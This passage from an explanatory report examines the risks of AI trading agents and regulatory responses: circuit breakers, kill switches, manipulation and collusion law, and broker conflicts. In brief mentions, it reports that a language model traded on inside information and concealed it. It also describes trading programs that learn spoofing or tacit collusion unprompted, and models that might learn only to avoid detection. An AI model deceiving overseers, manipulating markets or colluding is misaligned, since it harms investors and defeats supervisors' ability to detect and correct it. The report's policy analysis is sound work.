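None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model. None described both tracing where news came from and confirming it with a second source. Seven of the designs had published code, but none of that code enforced a limit on losses or positions independently of the model. The code for four of them also lacked a component described in the paper or documentation. Developers have since moved several of the designs to newer models, but this doesn't add the missing controls.

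Commercial agents may be better protected than the designs rated here. A low rating means a paper did not describe a control, and some of the designs were never meant to trade with real money. None of the published code could send an order to a broker, so a user would have to add that function and could add limits too.

Wang and Saxena estimated the harm from the missing controls by testing how three recent language models traded a single position, then putting hundreds of agents that behaved the same way into a simulated market. All three models sold everything after one false headline. When 400 agents did the same, the market crashed in every run because they sold at almost the same time. In a separate test without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

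Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies did not start in any of the 300 runs with the false headline. This is good evidence that simple controls can work even when the model makes bad decisions. However, the size of the crash depends on how many agents trade the share and how similarly they behave.

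A loss limit that blocks further orders reduces selling in a crash, but one that automatically sells a losing position can increase it, as forced sales did in August 2007.

Savers have no risk department to install these controls, so their brokers or the agents' developers would have to do it. A broker's usual checks on size, price and exposure would not be enough. If 400 savers' agents each sell a few hundred shares at the market price, every order can pass those checks, and no broker knows what other brokers' customers are about to sell.

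## Rules for the whole market: trading halts, manipulation law and supervision

Trading firms have the same problem as those brokers, because their controls cover only their own orders. Suppose 200 funds each hold $5 million of the $50 share, and each sells if the price falls 1%. Forty of them buy forecasts from one vendor, and a faulty update makes all 40 sell. Their sales total $200 million, or two-fifths of a normal day's trading, and by the earlier formula push the price down by about 1.1%. That fall triggers the loss limits of the other 160 funds, which sell too. Total sales reach $1 billion and, if the formula holds for amounts this large, the price falls by about 2.4% overall.

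The 160 funds had accurate forecasts and sensible limits, but the limits made the fall worse. None of these funds has much reason to behave differently. A fund that sells lowers the price for every other holder but bears only its own losses, and a fund that kept its holdings to protect the others would be taking more risk itself.

Breeden (2026) argued in *Agents of change* that regulators must now ask whether the whole system can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses them well. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly thought in November that AI agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended.

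### How a trading halt works

US exchanges pause the whole share market when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause |
| 13% | Another 15-minute pause |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

The 15-minute pauses don't apply after 3:25 pm.

After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced a separate rule for individual shares. Exchanges average a share's price over the previous five minutes and prevent trades at prices too far from that average. The limit is normally 5% for large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

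This rule catches sudden jumps better than steady falls, because the average follows the price down. A share that loses 1% a minute is typically only about 3% below its recent average, so it could fall 18% in 20 minutes without triggering a trading pause.

A trading pause gives people time to check the news and buyers time to arrive, but it helps only if something changes before trading resumes. If programs at 40 funds have misread a headline, someone at each fund can read the headline and switch the program off. An automated agent that trades overnight for a saver may have nobody watching it, and could send the same order again when the market reopens.

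Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) reviewed the case for halts in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the EU's financial system. They cite a study of EU trading data as evidence that halts reduce volatility. However, before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate the effect of halts, because halts start when trading is most volatile, and volatility would usually have fallen somewhat anyway. A fairer test would compare halts with similar falls that stopped just short of the threshold for triggering one.

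### Rushing to sell before the halt

The prospect of a halt can also make a fall worse. Suppose a fund has to raise $10 million before the close, and the market is already down 6%. Selling in a hurry costs the fund 1%. If it waits and the fall reaches 7%, trading halts, and the fund expects to get 3% less when trading resumes. It is therefore better off selling now if it thinks the chance of a halt is more than one in three, and its own sales make a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a theoretical model by Hui Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Cecchetti and colleagues, volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold.

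China may have seen this effect in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities dropped the rule that night, after four trading days.

The US record is more encouraging. The market-wide rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. Exchanges and trading firms later reviewed the episode and found no significant magnet effect, though the exchanges were judging their own system.

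The distance between thresholds, which was two percentage points in China and is six in the US, may explain the difference. During the only earlier US market-wide halt, in October 1997, the thresholds were less than three points apart, and prices reached the next one within half an hour of reopening. There have been too few halts to confirm this explanation.

Prediction programs could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can update the estimated chance of a halt every second and sell before people notice the danger. Some European exchanges have kept their exact thresholds secret, which makes such forecasts harder, but a program could estimate them from past halts.

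Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to apply circuit breakers more widely and more often as AI spreads, probably with AI's help. They also warn that badly designed rules could drive trading to other countries. More halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were funds that held baskets of shares, and market makers struggled to price a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading.

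### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented this as a question for research, including the simulations in Project Logos, and did not say who would operate these controls.

There are several candidates, and each has a different weakness:

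- A securities regulator could do it. The SEC can already suspend all trading on US exchanges in an emergency, unless the president objects, but that stops everyone and not just AI traders.
- An exchange can act faster and can cut off a member firm. However, it sees only its own market and may not know which orders come from AI.
- An AI vendor could shut down the faulty model. That would also disable the model for customers who were using it to buy, or for something unrelated to trading.
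- A payment or settlement system could refuse an agent's transactions. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes such systems as practical and reversible points of control over AI agents.

Denton's idea fits payments better than share trading. US share trades settle one business day after they are made, by which time a crash may be over. If the system then blocked settlement of an agent's purchases, the sellers would not be paid.

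A switch aimed only at AI could also remove the buyers that a falling market needs. Suppose these orders arrive in one minute:

| | AI traders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Buying | $70 million | $20 million | $90 million |

Suppose sales exceed purchases by $10 million. Switching off the AI traders removes more than half of the selling but even more of the buying, so the gap grows to $20 million. If the AI traders had instead been selling $80 million and buying $50 million, switching them off would have cut the gap from $50 million to $20 million. Whoever controlled the switch would need to know within minutes whether AI traders as a group were net buyers or net sellers.

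The same people would have to identify the AI traders, which is also difficult. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee wants institutions to be able to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Until they can, an ordinary halt seems safer, because it stops all buyers and sellers, so nobody has to decide which programs are faulty.

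### Manipulation that nobody intended

US law on market manipulation depends heavily on what the trader meant to do. Spoofing in futures markets, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades with it. Intent is a useful test because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change, so cancellations alone prove little.

In FMSB's hypothetical case, a reinforcement-learning program learns by itself to place and cancel large orders. Nobody at the firm intended this, and the program's table of numbers doesn't contain an intention in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors could try a broader US ban on fraud and manipulation, for which courts generally accept recklessness, or ignoring an obvious danger. That ban might apply to a firm that saw the behaviour in testing and used the program anyway. It is less likely to cover a firm that never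 looked for the behaviour, which gives firms a reason to test less thoroughly.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends more on effects. It covers orders that are likely to mislead others about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. Regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but EU law requires intent for the serious offences that countries must treat as crimes. The UK kept a similar civil regime after leaving the EU.

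Hall argued in 2024 that UK conduct rules already make trading managers responsible for what their algorithms do, including any trouble that results from choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Hall also suggested training trading models to follow the regulators' rule book, much as Anthropic had trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". Firms would then have to test whether the model had learned to comply or only to avoid detection.

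### Collusion without an agreement

Learned collusion is harder to address under either US or EU law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade, but the Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion is not unlawful by itself. EU law also bans "concerted practices", which require some coordination between firms but not a full agreement. Firms are still allowed to adapt independently to what they see their competitors do.

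An earlier scandal shows how much investigators rely on evidence of what people said to each other. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the spread on those shares at 25 cents or more. After newspapers covered the finding, spreads on several of the largest shares fell by nearly half. Government investigators listened to thousands of hours of recorded phone calls and found dealers pressing others to keep to the convention. The dealers later paid more than $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

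If programs had learned the same convention, there would have been no calls to listen to. The prices would have looked just as suspicious, but a court might well have found no agreement.

The table applies these rules to three behaviors that trading programs might learn, assuming that nobody at the firms planned or knew about them.

| Learned behaviour | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Placing large orders and cancelling them | Hard to punish without intent or recklessness | Probably covered if the orders mislead others |
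| Inflating a bubble and selling to trend-followers | Hard to punish without intent or recklessness | Probably covered if the price is artificial |
| Holding back from trading so that rivals do the same | Probably legal without an agreement | Probably legal without coordination |

The last row describes the programs in Dou and colleagues' first study. Manipulation law is of little use against them, even in the EU, because traders have no general duty to trade and a small genuine order misleads nobody. The programs in Dou's later study, which create bubbles together, are harder to defend legally.

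### Changing the legal test

In 2023 the US senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a bill that would have made anyone using an AI model in securities markets responsible for what it did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent misconduct. Congress did not pass it.

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington suggested instead that the law ban product-pricing programs with features that sustain high prices, such as punishing a rival's price cut. Investigators would test programs directly for those features. To apply this to trading, investigators could repeat Dou and colleagues' experiment by forcing one program to trade aggressively and watching how the others respond.

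This test would work better in a simulation than in a real market. When a large aggressive order arrives, an honest market maker widens its spread because the trader may have better information, and that could look like punishment. The test would also miss collusion through "artificial stupidity", where programs earn too much but never punish each other.

Enforcing a law based purely on effects would require knowing what prices would have been under competition. Researchers can calculate those prices in a simulated market, but nobody can observe them in a real one. If the spread on a share rises from two cents to four, market makers' programs may have learned to collude, or the share may have become riskier to hold.

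Such a law could also be unfair, because the same program might compete with one rival and collude with another, and its owner can't inspect the rival's code. Some market makers might withdraw rather than accept that risk, and investors would then pay wider spreads.

A duty to take reasonable steps to prevent manipulation seems the most workable option. Firms would no longer benefit from not checking what their programs do, and courts wouldn't have to decide what a program intended. For collusion, regulators would first have to define a reasonable test, and none is standard yet. Cecchetti and colleagues say that rules on market abuse and insider trading may need amending, partly because a language model has traded on inside information and hidden it, but they don't propose new wording.

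### When a broker's program serves the broker

In July 2023, the SEC tried to address another possible misuse of prediction, in which brokers and advisers steer customers towards whatever earns the firm the most money.

Suppose a broker with a million customers earns $1 from each trade. It trains a model to predict which phone alerts will make each customer trade, and the average customer goes from two trades a month to three. The broker earns another $1 million a month. The program has encouraged speculation because its reward was the broker's revenue, even though nobody has manipulated the market or given a false forecast.

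The SEC's proposal would have required firms to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first. If it did, they would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling customers about it would not have been enough.

Critics objected mainly to the definition of the technology, which covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour or outcomes. They said this could include an ordinary spreadsheet. Industry groups also argued that the cost of checking every tool would discourage useful ones. Brokers already had to act in customers' best interests when recommending investments. Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal.

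The objection to the definition was strong, because a rule that treats a retirement calculator like a program trained to increase trading will waste a lot of effort. But the existing duty applies mainly to recommendations, and an alert that a share has risen 8% may not count as one, even if a model chose it because this customer tends to buy after such alerts.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future rule would need a new proposal. The EU took a narrower approach and banned payment for order flow, in which trading firms pay brokers to send them customers' orders. The last national exemption expired in June 2026. The ban removes one reason for brokers to encourage trading, whatever technology they use, but leaves others, such as commissions and interest on loans to customers.

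### Warnings from supervisors

The Bank of England's public position has changed gradually over the past year. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually speak to the firms involved before regulators.

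The committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that the Bank rejected the accusation in April, citing its scenario analysis and its tests of herding by AI agents. Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly.

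Hall gave another speech on 11 November, listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as *Principals and Agents*. According to Jakubowski, Hall warned of collusion and said that trading agents could also amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank's stability report, published two weeks later, noted recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in interacting groups. The committee still considered agents' role in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority.

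Other supervisors worry more about shared models than about autonomy. Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability* describes a 2025 report by Canada's securities regulators, which found that heavy reliance on a few AI models could harm liquidity and affect volatility. An earlier Bank of England paper made a similar point about herding, but according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, it also described how AI could reduce herding through better risk management and strategies more closely suited to each investor.

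These warnings are judgements about what could happen, and none includes a probability estimate. Supervisors also have a reason to warn early, because people will blame them more for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes.

### The European proposals

Cecchetti and colleagues made more specific proposals than most. Their report isn't one of the ESRB's formal recommendations, which authorities must either follow or explain why not. They suggest that authorities:

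- adjust the capital and liquid assets that financial institutions must hold, and consider extra requirements for a bank that uses AI imprudently
- label financial products that use AI
- make AI providers and users bear some of the risk, and require users to have enough expertise
- give supervisors better technology and more staff
- check whether central banks can lend quickly enough, and to enough kinds of institution, in a fast-moving crisis.

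Limits on borrowing are probably the best understood of the available tools, because they reduce forced selling whatever caused the loss. To return to its previous leverage after a loss, a fund has to make a:

forced sale = (leverage − 1) × loss

If leverage were limited to three times instead of five, the leveraged fund in the earlier example would have to sell $4 million of shares after the same $2 million loss, instead of $8 million. A supervisor can apply such a limit without knowing whether a person, an old statistical model or a language model chose the shares. But tighter limits also leave funds with less money to buy from others in a panic, and tightening a limit during the panic forces more sales.

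In January 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility that can lend to some pension funds and insurers in a crisis, so that they don't have to sell government bonds. Faster markets would make such emergency loans more useful, but funds that expect to be rescued may borrow more beforehand.

Labels look less promising. A fund whose managers use AI to summarise reports could carry the same label as one that lets a program choose every trade. The AI-washing cases also suggest that some sellers would welcome the label as advertising.

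The ESRB's advisers point out that most AI providers are based outside the EU and are not financial institutions, so financial supervisors have little direct power over them. An EU law partly addresses this by letting supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers to the financial sector. Supervisors named the first 19 in November 2025, including Bloomberg and the largest cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

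### Whether existing rules are enough

Many regulators and firms think technology-neutral rules, which apply the same way whatever method produced a trade, can handle AI. FMSB and the FCA broadly take this view. Cecchetti and colleagues think financial regulators' existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities recalibrate them, but add that AI could change finance so much that authorities would have to start again.

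There are good reasons to write rules for the whole market rather than for AI alone. A crash does the same damage whether people or programs cause it, and a rule for AI needs a definition of AI, which was the weak point of the SEC's proposal. Firms could also avoid such a rule by switching to older programs that are no safer. A rule written for AI would probably not have covered the selling program in the 2010 flash crash.

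Breeden was less confident, saying that authorities must keep asking whether these rules are still sufficient, since nobody designed them with autonomous agents in mind. Whether they are sufficient seems to depend on the kind of rule. Trading halts and borrowing limits apply regardless of who or what made a decision, but laws that require intent or an agreement do not, even though their wording never mentions technology. For example, two firms whose programs learn to keep spreads wide are probably not breaking the law, though two traders who agreed to do so by text message would be.

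Supervisors also need information that neutral rules don't provide. EU trading records identify the algorithm behind a decision, but each firm chooses its own codes, so the records don't show when two firms use the same vendor's model. The main US database tracks orders across brokers and exchanges but doesn't record which AI model, if any, was involved. Adding the model and its supplier to these records wouldn't restrict anyone's trading, and after a sudden fall it would let supervisors check whether the funds that sold first had all bought their forecasts from the same company.
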